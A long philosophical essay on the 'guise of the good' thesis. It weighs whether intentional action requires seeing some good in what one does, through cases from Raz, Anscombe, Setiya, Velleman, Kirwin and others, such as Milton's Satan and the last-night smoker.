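The weak point is the step from guidance to approval. The radio man believes that turning the knob will switch the radio on, and this belief guides his hand to the knob, but he does not seem to have approved of anything.

Raz discusses several people much like the radio man. Rachel, a kleptomaniac, leaves a supermarket with a tin of pickled gherkins that she hasn't paid for. Jane, acting on a suggestion made to her under hypnosis, puts on a dress, takes it off and returns it to the wardrobe. Both women know what they are doing and control how they do it, but they deny that they saw any reason to do it, and Raz believes them. He counts their actions as real exceptions to the guise of the good, but not as refutations of it, because something has interfered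 with the women's normal powers of agency and they act intentionally only in some respects. He says that philosophers should not even try to give a theory of action that has no exceptions.

Raz treats Johnny differently. Johnny is a grown man who sits in the bath, announces that he is a fish and slaps the water with his palm. When asked why, he says that it's what fish do. The suggestion that there was some value in it puzzles him. Raz insists that Johnny nevertheless believes there was, and that we may infer this partly from the fact that he acted intentionally. This looks circular, but Raz compares it with inferring that Johnny believes his brother is unmarried from his belief that his brother is a bachelor.

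As Raz admits, that comparison can only persuade someone who already accepts the guise of the good. But he also has some independent evidence about Johnny. Playing at being a fish is obviously fun, and nothing else seems to explain why Johnny slapped the water. There is no obvious good that Rachel and Jane could have seen in their actions, whereas kleptomania and hypnosis explain what they did. By these tests the radio man belongs with Rachel. He is then an exception to Raz's thesis about intentional action, but not to the narrower thesis about acting for a reason, since he has no reason of his own for turning on radios.

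Raz also concedes that people often do things intentionally but for no reason, such as running a hand through their hair or scratching idly at a table. So he restricts proposition 1 to actions performed with what he calls an *independent* intention, one that someone could have without yet acting on it, such as the intention to fly to New York next week.

He also considers Ignatius, who puts a bomb on a passenger flight to destroy some incriminating documents, knowing that everyone on board will die. Raz thinks that Ignatius kills the passengers intentionally, although he may see no reason to kill them. (Anscombe would presumably disagree, since she thinks the man at the pump doesn't intentionally poison anyone if he knows about the poison but is only doing his job.) Raz says that Ignatius has no separate intention to kill that we would need to explain. The aim of destroying the documents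 guides him, and he does see some good in that.

### One piece of knowledge or two?

Raz argues in several steps from knowing what one is doing to seeing good in it. Frey (2017), in *Action, Knowledge, and Human Goodness*, a conference paper on Anscombe, thinks no steps are needed, because knowing what one is doing *is* knowing the supposed good of doing it. Most philosophers treat the two as separate. Setiya and Velleman, for instance, accept that agents know what they are intentionally doing but reject the guise of the good. Davidson accepts a version of the guise of the good but denies that agents must know what they are intentionally doing.

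Frey starts from the idea that an end makes many movements into one action. She borrows a comparison with mitosis, in which a cell's chromosomal material splits up. In an amoeba this is part of reproduction, while in a human being it is part of growth or self-maintenance. We can't tell which is happening just by looking harder at the cell, because we have to know what the splitting is for. Similarly, the movements of the man at the pump are part of a poisoning because of the end they serve. But mitosis goes on whether or not anyone knows what it is for, whereas the pumping is part of a poisoning only because the man himself connects the two. So when he knows what he is doing, he knows how each thing he does serves his end.

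We can write these connections as a *practical syllogism*, an argument from what the agent wants and how he can get it to his action. The man at the pump wants to be rid of the people in the house, poisoned water will do that, and working the pump will send them poisoned water, so he works the pump. Frey holds that the premises show what good his action would realise, and that he knows this good just by knowing how the parts of his action are connected. The good is only what the agent supposes to be good. In one of Anscombe's examples, a Nazi reasons his way to murdering children from the premise that this befits a Nazi in his final hours.

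Frey's claim works well for means but less well for ends. A man who knows that he is pumping to fill the cistern knows what his pumping is good for. The radio man also knows what crossing the room is good for, but he cannot say what is good about a radio's being on. Frey could reply that the radio man is not a typical agent, since she thinks we understand actions done for no further reason only by comparing them with ordinary ones. But the carbon copier seems ordinary enough, and he sees the good of having ten copies without knowing whether he is making them. It seems safer to say that someone who knows what he is doing usually has some idea of what it is good for.

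### Dave and the coffee drinker

If seeing good in an action is what makes it intelligible, then an action that someone thinks he should do ought to make sense to him. It occurred to Dave that he *should* kneel and let the car hit him, and this "seemed to make perfect sense", yet he had no answer for the driver. He says that he had never considered suicide before, and he does not remember being depressed or even sad that night.

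Setiya raises the same difficulty for the guise of the good with an example he adapts from Raz. Raz wrote, "I cannot choose to have coffee because I love Sophocles," to illustrate the idea that people can choose only for what they take to be good reasons. Setiya imagines two people discussing a woman who is drinking coffee because she loves Sophocles. One protests that this makes no sense. The other replies that it does, because she thinks her love of Sophocles is a reason to drink coffee. This reply doesn't help at all, because an action that makes no sense to begin with doesn't start to make sense when we learn that the agent thinks well of it.

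Boswell agrees that merely thinking that something is good, or that one should do it, does not make it intelligible, but he replies that the agent must see a *specific kind* of good in it. Suppose the woman thinks drinking coffee honours Sophocles. We may wonder where she got this idea, but both she and we can see a point in honouring a great writer.

He says much the same about the man who spray-paints his left shoe to make it heavier. A puzzled friend asks whether this is performance art on the theme of asymmetry, or whether someone is going to weigh the shoes as part of a game, and the man says no to both. A yes to either would have made sense of what he was doing by connecting the shoe's weight with a kind of good, such as artistic value or winning.

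Boswell defends the claim that a specific good can be a reason for acting although "good" cannot, by comparing reasons for action with reasons for belief. If somebody asks why you believe that it rained last night, "Because it's true" is not a proper answer, even though belief aims at truth. You need to mention something like the wet pavement. Likewise, if action aims at the good, "Because it's good" cannot be anyone's reason for acting. A reason has to show *how* the action is good. I find this convincing, and it fits Anscombe's view that "a good thing to have" is only the general form of a desirability characterisation.

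Derek Baker raises a version of Setiya's objection. In his example, a woman has a blind urge to turn a knob anticlockwise. She also feels that there is a reason to turn it, though she knows the feeling is inaccurate. Baker says that this feeling makes her action no more intelligible. Boswell agrees, but changes the example so that the woman is locked in a dungeon and desperately feels that turning the knob will set her free, although she knows it won't. Now she can see a point in turning it, even if she has no hope of getting out.

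Someone might still argue that the bare thought that he should kneel could make Dave's kneeling intelligible, provided that the thought itself made sense. Boswell replies that we can easily make sense of the thought that one should kneel in front of a car if we imagine a man who believes that kneeling is the only way to save five children tied to the road farther on. But then we have given the man a specific good to aim at, which is saving the children's lives.

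Another objection is that someone can recognise a specific good and still see no point in pursuing it. Boswell discusses a miser who always judges that it would be charitable to give his employees bonuses but is entirely unmoved by the idea. Boswell answers that the miser merely assents to a proposition about charity and does not really *see* the value of giving bonuses. There does seem to be such a difference. But unless we can tell whether the miser sees the value without asking whether bonuses make sense to him, the answer assumes what Boswell is trying to show.

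Boswell says that if the coffee drinker just has an inexplicable feeling that coffee honours Sophocles, she has an odd theory of honour, and that we would understand her if we learned how she came to hold it. He contrasts her with a man who puts a book on his roof because this will bring the number of green books there to seventeen, which seems to him the number he ought to have. No matter how the man came to think so, we would still feel that this could not be his whole reason.

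Dave's silence may not be as decisive as it looks, because people can see something in an action before they can say what it is. In *The Object of Desire*, Platts describes an outsider trying to understand an alien community. He joins in its life until he feels moved to take part in one of its rituals, such as gnawing the bones of the dead or polishing the car on a Sunday morning. He sees the ritual as "somehow desirable" but cannot yet say how. Platts thinks this outsider already has a partial understanding, and that many of us are in the same position with many of our own desires. A lonely husband away from home may kiss a photograph of his wife before he goes to sleep, without being able to say what is good about doing so.

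Boswell can account for the husband, because he allows that people may be aware of a good they have no concept of. But then Dave, too, may have seen a specific good in kneeling, even though he could not answer the driver. The better evidence that he saw none is that he still had no idea some 25 years later, whereas the outsider might learn what the ritual is for, and the husband might come to say that what he does makes him feel less alone.

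### Whether the good must be part of what one thinks

If agents must see a specific kind of good, some versions of the guise of the good may face a problem. Boswell distinguishes two models that locate the good differently when somebody wants, say, a treat.

On the *assertoric* model, she represents the treat as good in some way, perhaps as tasty, so goodness is part of the content of her thought. She must also represent it in the way that belief or perception does, and not just imagine it. Seeing John Rawls in the doorway gives you some reason to believe he is there, but merely imagining him there gives you none.

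On the *attitudinal* model, the content of her desire may simply be that she eats the treat. To desire something is already to present it as good, so she needs no thought about goodness.

The attitudinal model is based on an analogy with belief. To believe that it is raining is to take it to be true that it is raining. Taking something to be true seems to belong to the attitude of believing and not to its content. If truth had to be part of the content, believing that it is raining would mean believing that it is true that it is raining, which would mean believing that it is true that it is true that it is raining, and so on forever. Goodness might likewise belong to the attitude of wanting and not to its content.

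Tenenbaum, who has defended a view of this kind, sees further advantages in it. The attitudinal model can explain how small children and animals want things, though they probably have no beliefs about value. It also fits better with some philosophers' view that practical reasoning ends in an action, because on the other model such reasoning ends in a belief that something is good.

Boswell argues that the attitudinal model faces a dilemma. If desire presents everything simply as good, or as the thing to do, then Dave's kneeling should have been intelligible to him, since it appeared to him that way. So desire must present its objects as good in specific ways, and Boswell considers two versions of this idea.

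The attitudinal theorist could say that an appetite for a treat *presents the treat as tasty*. But tastiness is a property of the treat, so this seems to mean that one takes it to be true that the treat is tasty, which makes tastiness part of the content. Boswell compares the belief that Steve is hairy, where "hairy" describes Steve and not a way of thinking about him. Truth is different because it is a property of the proposition that it is raining, not of the rain.

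Alternatively, she could say, as Tenenbaum does, that people desire things *in* specific ways. Sue is throwing stones at Ms S's boat, and we understand why when we learn that she *enviously* wants to damage it. But Sue may not know that she is envious. She may think only that Ms S is at fault and deserves to be humbled. Her envy then explains why she throws the stones without being one of her reasons, just as a repressed wish for his father's forgiveness might explain why Dave knelt. If we add that Sue must be conscious of some good in damaging the boat, Boswell replies that whatever she is conscious of is part of the content of her consciousness, which puts the good back in the content.

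The attitudinal theorist might reply that the content of a desire supplies the specific feature and the attitude supplies the goodness. A woman who wants to honour Sophocles would then, in wanting this, present it as good. But the shoe painter also wants something specific, a heavier left shoe, and if all desire presents its object as good, his does too. The theorist therefore has to explain why honour gives an action a point when extra weight does not. If she says that honour is a kind of good and the agent is aware of it as such, she has more or less accepted the assertoric model.

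The dilemma seems to work against anyone who wants to keep all evaluative notions out of the content of desire. I am less sure how much damage this does, because few people would deny that we want treats as tasty and medicines as healthy. An attitudinal theorist could grant that such contents are evaluative and still hold that no one needs to have the more general thought "this is good".

### Does the reply make the thesis trivial?

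Defenders of the guise of the good use "good" very broadly. Raz imagines a miner who votes on principle against closing his colliery, though he has no hope of saving it. The miner may insist that his vote does no good. Raz answers that the miner still believes his vote has value in a broader sense, since he thinks a sound principle requires it. Boswell suggests that "guise of justificatory force" would be a more accurate name. If the notion is this broad, a defender might be able to find a "specific kind of good" behind any action.

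The thesis would be trivial if "she sees it as good" just meant "it makes sense to her", and Boswell points out that even Setiya could then accept it. Boswell therefore insists that an action makes sense to an agent *because* she sees a kind of good in it, not the other way round. Orsi's *The Guise of the Good*, a survey with the same title as Tenenbaum's, similarly warns against identifying desire with seeing something as good while treating desire as the more basic of the two.

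But to know that he has the order right, we would need to identify the kinds of good without first asking which actions make sense, and that is hard to do. We might say that something is a kind of good if it ends the question "Why do you want that?" Gosling imagines a lover of good food who has become convinced that only healthy food is enjoyable, and so orders a nut cutlet. He wants it because it is healthy, but we can still ask why he wants healthy food, and his answer is pleasure. We might then require him to say that he wants the cutlet *just* because it is healthy. That ends the questions, but so does wanting something just because it is an apple, and being an apple is not a kind of good.

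Gosling describes another problem case, in which a man on holiday is wandering round a small town looking for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. If we ask him what is good about breakfast, the question surprises him. He can say that it keeps you going through the morning, but he had never thought of that, and it isn't why he set out. Yet he is plainly looking for the restaurant for a reason. We must either count breakfast itself as a kind of good, in which case we will soon have to add lunch and tea, or say that his reasoning is in some way substandard. Gosling finds the second option fairly plausible, since the man's pursuit of breakfast is not one of his more considered practices, but he doubts that it shows any inadequacy in the man.

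Raz could say that the man believes breakfast is worth having even though the thought is not in his mind. People have many such beliefs. Raz believes that his mother was 30 when he was born, and he says he had not thought about it for some twenty years. But if the only sign of the man's belief is that he is looking for breakfast, his case is like that of Johnny in the bath, and the thesis does come close to being trivial.

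The thesis as a whole, though, is not trivial. It implies that Dave and the shoe painter did not act for reasons of their own, and one can sensibly disagree. A critic might say that the shoe painter has a good, if peculiar, explanatory reason: the paint will make his shoe heavier. Boswell's main reply is that we find it hard to believe that such a consideration could make sense to anybody by itself. The support the thesis gets from intelligibility therefore depends heavily on what we think about a few very odd people.

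Lenman agrees that a single brute desire does not make an action intelligible, but he thinks more desires can supply what is missing. A man might turn on a radio because he wants to hear music, which he expects to enjoy. He also thinks he might come to regret a life without pleasure, and he knows people tend not to like those who never have any fun, and he wants them to like him. His action comes to make sense as we add these details, though we have mentioned only what he wants and believes. In Lenman's view, the features we call desirable are "the children rather than the parents" of our stable habits of wanting and liking things.

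This fits breakfast well, since breakfast has a settled place among the things people want, even if they have never thought about what is good in it. It also explains why art or a game would have helped the shoe painter. But a stable pattern of desires does not seem to be enough. Suppose the radio man saves up to visit trade fairs, befriends electricians and learns to pick locks, all to turn on more radios. His desires are now numerous, stable and highly organised, but he may still see no point in any of it. Lenman's music lover is easier to understand because he wants pleasure and the liking of other people, which Anscombe would call forms of good.

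## Satan and the defaced photograph: understanding without approval

The man who wants a saucer of mud cannot say what is good about it. Milton's Satan seems to go further and choose an end because it is bad. In Book IV of *Paradise Lost* he has lost his war against God, sees no way back to heaven and says, "Evil be thou my good." He knows what he means to do and can plan it in detail, so he isn't bewildered as Dave was when the driver questioned him. But if he has really turned against everything good, he sees no good in doing it.

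Anscombe thinks we can make sense of Satan if we go on asking him questions. Suppose we ask what the good of evil is, and he replies that the good of it is that it's bad. This is not yet a desirability characterisation, but it is intelligible, because we can ask what is good about its being bad. He might then condemn good as "impotent, slavish, and inglorious". By making evil his good, he gets what Anscombe calls "my intact liberty in the unsubmissiveness of my will". Liberty is a form of good, so our questions can stop there.

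Kirwin's *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action* points out that "good" and "evil" here can be read as *morally* good and bad. On this reading, Satan gives up moral goodness for other goods, such as liberty and power. The same distinction answers many supposed counterexamples. The encyclopedia entry *Guise of the Good* notes that psychopaths and amoralists may care nothing for what is morally good and still pursue what they think good in some other way.

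In "The Guise of the Good" (1992), J. David Velleman objects that Anscombe's reading of Satan removes what makes him satanic, because her Satan is trying to get things right. This Satan has rejected the good only after finding faults in it, and he still loves liberty and glory, so Velleman calls him "a rather sappy Satan". Velleman thinks a truly satanic Satan would oppose goodness of every kind, including liberty and glory.

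Kirwin remarks that people who have spent much time with someone who ruthlessly pursues his own liberty and glory probably wouldn't call him sappy. Velleman's wider complaint is that philosophers have mistaken one rather bland kind of person, "a square", for agents in general. Raz replies that the guise of the good fits Hitler and religious fanatics more easily than it fits the local grocer, presumably because fanatics have no doubt about the value of what they do. Both replies are fair, but they show only that someone who loves a form of good can be dreadful, while Velleman wants to know whether someone could pursue evil without loving any form of good.

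Milton's lines partly support both sides. Just before the famous words, Satan says that all good is lost to him, which fits Velleman's view. Just after them, he reckons that evil will at least let him divide the universe with God and perhaps rule more than half of it, which sounds like Anscombe's Satan. New Ohio Review's *Milton's Satan and the Grammar of Evil* (2017) points to an earlier moment in the speech, when Satan asks himself whether he had the free will to stay loyal, admits that he had, and then blames heaven's love instead. If he keeps presenting himself as someone who had no choice, he may value his liberty less than Anscombe suggests.

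Velleman still holds that he cannot act for reasons unless he cares about doing what is justified or, as he prefers to put it, what makes sense. But a person can care about that without caring about the good, because in light of a mood like despair it makes sense to do something bad. Gregory distinguishes the claim that we desire to act only in ways we believe to be good from the claim that we desire to act only in ways we believe we have normative reason to act in. Velleman rejects the first and accepts something close to the second.

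Despair may involve more apparent goods than Velleman supposes. Fremstedal (2019), in *Demonic despair under the guise of the good*, groups Kierkegaard with Anscombe against Velleman. In *The Sickness unto Death*, Kierkegaard compares a person in demonic despair to a slip of the pen that becomes conscious of itself and refuses to let the author correct it, so that it can stand as proof that he is a bad author. Although the slip hates its author, its refusal has a point because it has a case to prove.

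### Stealing pears

Augustine says in his *Confessions* that when he stole some pears as a boy he had "no inducement to evil but the evil itself". Raz compares the theft to what he calls *anomic* conduct, in which people defy value rather than merely being mistaken about what is valuable. He thinks the guise of the good can accommodate such conduct and the anomic reasons behind it, since even people who defy value find something attractive in what they do.

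Defiance can be attractive. Augustine looked for more in his theft of the pears than a love of evil. He wondered whether he had been imitating God's omnipotence by doing what was forbidden and getting away with it, and he was sure that he would not have stolen them on his own. So he seems to have found some liberty and company in the theft, although he didn't care about the pears.

Raz (2016), in *The Guise of the Bad*, separates two things that acting under the guise of the bad might mean. On the *motive version*, someone is motivated by the features that make an action bad, and has no false beliefs about those features. On the *normative version*, she believes the action's badness makes it worth doing, and does it for that reason.

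People often hide bad motives from themselves. A man who wants revenge for an accident may persuade himself that the other driver hit him deliberately and deserves to suffer. Raz calls such a belief a *masking belief*. The man thinks he is acting on it, but it only hides from him that his wish for revenge produces his action.

The normative version is the greater threat to the guise of the good. Raz says that when someone claims to do something because it is bad, we usually have to look for a further thought, such as that hurting people is fun or that the act will shock the neighbours. In either case, the agent sees some good in the act. But Raz also imagines a *Luciferian*, who wants to defy the limits of thought. The Luciferian knows that badness cannot be a reason for doing anything and tries to make it one, much as someone might want to add one to one without getting two.

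Raz thinks the Luciferian must fail, and he gives two accounts of what happens when the Luciferian tries. The Luciferian may come to believe, irrationally, that his own choice has turned the badness into a reason. If he really acts on that belief, the guise of the good must allow an exception. Alternatively, the belief may be a masking belief, in which case he acts intentionally but not for a reason, and the thesis needs no exception.

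It is hard to choose between these accounts, but the Luciferian makes some sense to us because we know what it is like to want to break a rule that binds everybody. If he thinks breaking this one is glorious, he is another lover of liberty, and Velleman would find him as sappy as Anscombe's Satan. If he doesn't, he is more like someone who keeps adding one and one in the hope of a new answer and cannot say why he wants one.

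### People whom the good leaves cold

Michael Stocker's "Desiring the Bad" (1979) draws on more familiar moods, such as apathy and despair, in which people can see what is good and not want it. A campaigner, for instance, may believe in her cause as firmly as ever but be too worn out to answer a letter about it. Stocker calls the view that we desire only what seems good "clearly and simply false", as quoted in Yao's *The Undesirable & the Adesirable* (2019).

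The guise of the good implies that people who act see some good in acting, not that people who see some good will act, so people like the campaigner are not counterexamples to it. But they are a problem for the view that seeing the good in something already involves wanting it. Boswell said that a miser unmoved by charity does not really *see* its value. That is less believable of the campaigner, who saw the value of her cause clearly enough last year and has only become tired since.

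Other people are drawn to the bad. Someone in a foul or desperate mood may want to destroy something precious to him, and choose to do so just because it seems bad to him.

Tenenbaum would say that destroying it still appears good to him. According to a review of his book *Appearances of the Good* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tenenbaum identifies desiring something with its appearing good to the agent from some evaluative perspective. Inigo Montoya, the swordsman in *The Princess Bride*, fits this description. He spends years learning to fence so that he can kill the man who murdered his father. Killing the murderer appears good from Inigo's standpoint because it avenges his father, though we may think it will do nobody any good. This end explains his training and organizes his life so completely that, once he has achieved it, he doesn't know what to do next.

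The man in the foul mood is not enough like Inigo for this reply to work, since he would not say that anything honourable or fitting comes of breaking what he loves. Some defenders of the guise of the good answer that Stocker's examples are irrelevant because the thesis concerns only the *form* of human action. In their view, anyone who sets himself an end, whatever it is, already treats it as worth pursuing.

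Yao argues that they cannot say this and also use the thesis to explain why some desires baffle us. If any end counts as apparently good once someone has set it, then so does the saucer of mud, and the thesis no longer explains what is wrong with wanting one. But if only certain ends can appear good, we have to look at what people actually want, and Stocker's examples become relevant again. The argument is strong, and it resembles Boswell's complaint that desire cannot make things intelligible by presenting them all simply as good.

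Yao instead thinks human beings can desire only what is *naturally attractive* to them, an idea she takes from Aristotle's remarks about what is naturally pleasant. In her view, much of what is naturally attractive, such as breaking things in a rage, neither is good nor appears good. She calls things without this attraction, such as a saucer of mud on its own, *adesirable*.

### The photograph

In "Arational Actions" (1991), Rosalind Hursthouse describes a woman who gouges the eyes out of a photograph of someone she hates. Hursthouse calls such actions *arational* because people do them intentionally, in the grip of an emotion, but not for a reason.

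Someone who believes that every intentional action is done for a reason will try to supply one here. They might suggest that the woman thinks she is hurting the person in the photograph, but she need not believe in magic, and if we asked her she would say that it is only a piece of paper. They might suggest, more plausibly, that she wants to vent her feelings, but this doesn't explain why she goes for the eyes, when tearing off a corner might give as much relief. Her hatred does explain it, since she hates that particular person, whose eyes they are. Kirwin makes a similar point about someone who smashes a plate in anger. Smashing the plate expresses his anger, but he need not do it *in order to* express it, and he may truthfully say, "I didn't do it for a reason. I did it because I was angry."

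Raz grants that expressive actions, such as kicking whatever is nearby in anger, are exceptions to the guise of the good. He restricts the thesis to independent intentions, which works for a kick. The restriction works less well if the woman remembers that the photograph is in the attic, goes up to look for it and comes down for the scissors. She now has an intention that persists while she fetches what she needs, although defacing the photograph makes no more sense as a way of achieving something good than it did before.

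The woman also differs from people who don't know what they are doing. Raz quotes Perry Smith, a murderer in Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*, who said he thought his victim was a very nice gentleman right up to the moment he cut his throat, and didn't realise what he had done until he heard the sound. Raz treats this as a marginal case because Smith had so little control. The woman with the scissors has considerable control and could say exactly what she is doing and why.

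Her case counts against the claim that an action can be intelligible to someone only if she sees some good in it. She knows she is attacking the picture out of hatred, and hatred makes the attack comprehensible. Her case does not refute the Intelligibility Constraint, which concerns only actions done for a reason.

### Setiya's argument

Defenders of the guise of the good can usually redescribe an example until it fits their thesis. Kieran Setiya therefore relies on a more general argument, which he gives in "Sympathy for the Devil" (2010). As Kirwin presents it, it goes like this:

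1. To answer the question "Why are you doing that?", it is enough for someone to have a belief of the form "I am doing this because p".
2. This belief is about what *explains* her action. It has the same implications whether she holds it about herself or somebody else holds it about her.
3. Somebody else can believe that she is acting because p without believing that p is a normative reason for what she is doing.
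4. So she can believe it of herself without believing that p counts in favour of what she is doing.
5. So she can act for a reason without seeing her action as justified in any way.

This rules out more than Velleman does, because for Setiya a consideration is an agent's reason if she acts on it, even if she doesn't think it supports her action.

Setiya illustrates his conclusion with a man who is giving up smoking at midnight. He decides to smoke a whole pack this evening because he won't be able to tomorrow. He knows that this doesn't justify it, and he won't even enjoy the cigarettes. Setiya also describes a man who runs out of a burning house while his family is trapped upstairs. The man agrees that in these circumstances the fire gives him no reason to save himself, but says it is still the reason for which he is running. Many people would say that the danger did count in favour of running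 but that his family's danger counted for more, so the smoker is the better example. Kirwin adds Gary Watson's case of a man who thinks sexual desire is the work of the devil. He can expect pleasure if he gives in to it, but he thinks that pleasure from the devil only makes things worse.

Kirwin warns that steps 2 to 4 can tempt us to assume, mistakenly, that whatever a person can coherently think about someone else's action, she can also think about her own. We can say of someone else, "She believes that it's raining, but it isn't," but it doesn't follow that anyone can straightforwardly think, "I believe that it's raining, but it isn't." Kirwin doesn't accuse Setiya of arguing this way, but the comparison shows that his argument can't rest on the onlooker's point of view alone.

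Kirwin nevertheless accepts his examples, because she would rather take these people at their word. The smoker flatly denies that there is anything good about smoking the pack. If he also believed, at some level, that smoking it was good, his beliefs would not be inconsistent in the ordinary way. A lecturer may believe that she is meeting a student on Tuesday, that tomorrow is Tuesday, and that she is free tomorrow, and she will agree to each of these if asked about it separately. Kirwin also rejects the suggestion that a *part* of the smoker sees some good in what he is doing, since a ship is not blue just because part of it is.

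Kirwin denies that such cases are ordinary intentional actions. If the running man really sees the fire as no reason to run, we will want to ask him again why he is running. He might say that fear overcame him, but then his running was hardly voluntary. He might say that he ran without thinking and is now going back, but then he has stopped doing what puzzled us. If neither is true, he can only repeat that the house is on fire. Kirwin thinks this makes him sound like someone reporting on his own behaviour, as if the action were happening through him. He can stop at any time, but he does not feel that he is fully the author of what he is doing. So she gives up the guise of the good as a condition on every intentional action and keeps it as an account of what intentional action is like when nothing is wrong with it.

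This matters because, for Kirwin, an agent's understanding of his action helps to make it the action it is. If the action baffles him, she says, it is to that extent less intentional. An onlooker who is baffled has merely failed to understand something that may be quite in order. Kirwin takes the same view of weakness of will, where an agent sees some good in what he does but thinks it isn't worth it.

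Many people will recognise what Kirwin describes, but her smoker seems more exasperated than baffled. He may know why he is lighting another cigarette. Tonight is his last chance, and he has always found it hard to let a last chance go. He would predict the same of himself with the last slice of cake. If he asks himself, "Why are you doing this?", he is complaining rather than asking for an explanation. He buys the pack, finds matches and watches the clock, so his steps form a single action in the ordinary way. His goals are also compatible, since he can smoke a pack before midnight and never smoke again, though he sees no good in smoking the pack.

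A different reply to Setiya concerns the basis of the agent's belief about her reason. If a therapist had told Dave in advance that he would kneel because he wanted his father's forgiveness, Dave might have had a belief of the form in step 1 that night, but the wish would still not have been his reason for kneeling. So the basis of such a belief matters as well as its content. Perhaps the right basis is that the agent judges, or is at least disposed to judge, that the consideration counts in favour of what she is doing.

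The first half of this reply is right, and anyone who defends step 1 will have to say more about the belief's basis. The second half is less secure. The smoker's belief that he is smoking because tonight is his last chance could rest on his decision to smoke for that reason, and he could make that decision without judging it a good one. Setiya also argues elsewhere that knowing an action would be good is not a way of knowing that one is doing it. The worn-out campaigner, for example, knows that it would be good to answer her letters but also knows that she isn't answering them.

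### Williams and ordinary wants

Satan, the smoker and the woman with the photograph are unusual, at least in the moments philosophers describe, but Bernard Williams objects to the guise of the good by appealing to ordinary wants. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he resists an attempt to derive morality from what every rational agent must want. The argument starts from the premise that agents must think the outcomes they want are good, and concludes that they must also think well of the freedom they need to secure those outcomes. Williams replies that a person who wants something takes an extra step in thinking it good.

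Orsi, in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, finds three arguments for this. First, calling something good suggests that other people could recognise it as good too, and we don't suggest this about everything we want. A man may want his own team to win without supposing that anybody else should see this as good. Second, a person can want something without thinking it would be good *for him*. That thought involves considering his longer-term interests, and many wants are too immediate for that, like the wish to crack the ice on a puddle as one walks past.

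The third argument concerns someone who places all the value in her life in satisfying one desire. Orsi's example is a person who places it all in a spiritual and celibate life but still desires sex. If wanting something meant seeing value in it, she could not want sex and still place all the value in her spiritual life. So the guise of the good seems to imply that she can have only one desire, which is absurd.

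Tenenbaum's idea of appearances might help, since sex could *appear* good to her although she judges that it isn't. Orsi answers that she would then have two conflicting evaluations, so she still would not have put all value into one thing. That doesn't seem to follow, because someone who has measured two lines and knows that they are equal has a settled view of their length, even if one still looks longer. But Kirwin points out a problem with this comparison. If a person acts on an appearance of goodness that she knows to be an illusion, it is doubtful whether she sees good in her action in any sense that defenders of the thesis had in mind.

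The second argument is weaker, because people can have a specific good in mind without thinking about their interests. Orsi holds that to see even a fleeting pleasure as good for oneself is to see it as making one's life better so far as it goes. But a child who wants a biscuit because it is tasty has given a desirability characterisation without needing to think about her life. The same goes for the satisfying crunch of the ice. Orsi also considers special kinds of goodness that would exist only for one person, or only here and now, and objects that philosophers would be inventing them to save the thesis, but that objection doesn't apply to tastiness or fun.

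### Making sense and being justified

Kirwin's and Setiya's views can be partly reconciled if making sense of an action and justifying it are different standards. On this position, intelligibility is the constitutive aim of intentional action. An action is intelligible to someone to the extent that she knows what she is doing and can make sense of it, and she can make sense of it by citing reasons that she would never offer as a justification. Being able to regard her reasons as good ones is a further ideal. The smoker would be better off if he met this ideal, but he can understand what he is doing without it.

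The case of the woman with the photograph gives some support to keeping the standards apart. Kirwin traces the smoker's alienation to the fact that he sees no good in smoking. But the woman may see no good in attacking the picture and still feel no distance from what she is doing, because she is doing it wholeheartedly. Kirwin can reply that her claim concerns actions done for reasons, and that the woman has none. Still, if someone can act wholeheartedly while seeing no good in the action, the smoker's alienation probably comes from something more, such as his wish to quit.

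Yao's limit still seems to apply. We understand Satan's pride, the pull of a last cigarette, and the satisfaction of attacking a picture of someone we hate, because such things attract people whether or not they are good. Nobody has produced an equally convincing example of an agent who understands why she is pursuing an end that has no attraction of any kind. Dave's case isn't such an example, because he could not explain his kneeling even to himself.

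The argument from the Intelligibility Constraint to the guise of the good works only if "intelligible" means the same thing throughout. If an action is intelligible to someone only when she sees a point in it, then it is nearly trivial that she must see some good in whatever is intelligible to her. But on that reading the Constraint is doubtful, because the smoker acts for a reason and sees no point in what he is doing. If an action is instead intelligible to someone when she can explain it by her own motives and character, the smoker satisfies the Constraint, but he can explain himself while thinking that every cigarette is a waste of money.

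## The walker who forgets his errand: self-understanding as the aim of action

Early in J. David Velleman's *Practical Reflection* (1989), a man walking up Fifth Avenue in New York suddenly realises that he doesn't know what he is doing. He can see that he is walking up Fifth Avenue, but he doesn't know why, so he stops to think. He might be on his way home from work, trying to catch a bus, or just out for a stroll.

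Unlike the man with his last pack of cigarettes, the walker may well be doing something worthwhile, and has only lost track of what it is. Velleman thinks the walker stops because he wants to know what he is doing, in a sense that includes knowing why, and that everyone who acts has this desire all the time, though we rarely notice it. In the doctoral thesis *Action, Reason and Will*, Ally (2025) reports that Velleman compares it to the desire to avoid pain, which affects how we chew and walk downstairs although we hardly ever think about it.

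The case is weaker evidence than it looks. The walker needs to remember his errand to know where to turn, so perhaps he stops only because he no longer knows where to go. He would then stop even if he had no interest in understanding himself. Ally adds that such lapses are rare, and that forgetting something reveals at most a passing wish to know it. Forgetting the name of the street where your family lived when you started school hardly reveals a fundamental drive to know it. But Velleman doesn't claim to have proved that the desire for self-understanding exists. Psychological experiments may give it some support, and he argues that it would explain a good deal about action that is otherwise puzzling, so we need to look at what he uses it to explain.

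### An expectation that makes itself true

In *Practical Reflection*, Velleman introduces his theory by asking what you see when you look at your face in the mirror. You are trying to see your face, but you are also presenting it to be seen. He thinks people likewise try both to understand their own conduct and to behave in ways they can understand.

A reviewer of *Practical Reflection* (1992) in *The Philosophical Review* explains the idea by distinguishing two ways of getting true beliefs. We can bring our beliefs into line with the facts, or the facts into line with our beliefs. If Larry wants to know what he is doing at noon, he can wait until noon and look around, or he can come to expect at breakfast that he will be in Gus's chair at noon, and then go and sit in it. Velleman thinks people rely mainly on the second way. In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*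 (2004), he writes that an agent makes sure he knows what he is doing by not doing anything until he knows that he is going to do it.

The desire to know makes the expectation effective. If Larry expects to be at the barber's and finds himself at the swimming pool, he will be as puzzled as the walker. Since he doesn't want to be puzzled, he has a motive for doing whatever he expects to do.

Velleman identifies an intention with an expectation that helps to bring about what is expected. Someone who intends to have a haircut expects to have one, and this expectation helps to make it happen. Davidson originally thought an intention consisted of a suitable desire and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of action now widely think that intentions involve something more. Velleman agrees, but he thinks the additional element is another belief.

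He also takes Anscombe's phrase "the cause of what it understands" more literally than Schwenkler does. Larry's expectation causes him to leave the house, whereas Schwenkler's formal cause is what makes some movements into an action of a certain kind.

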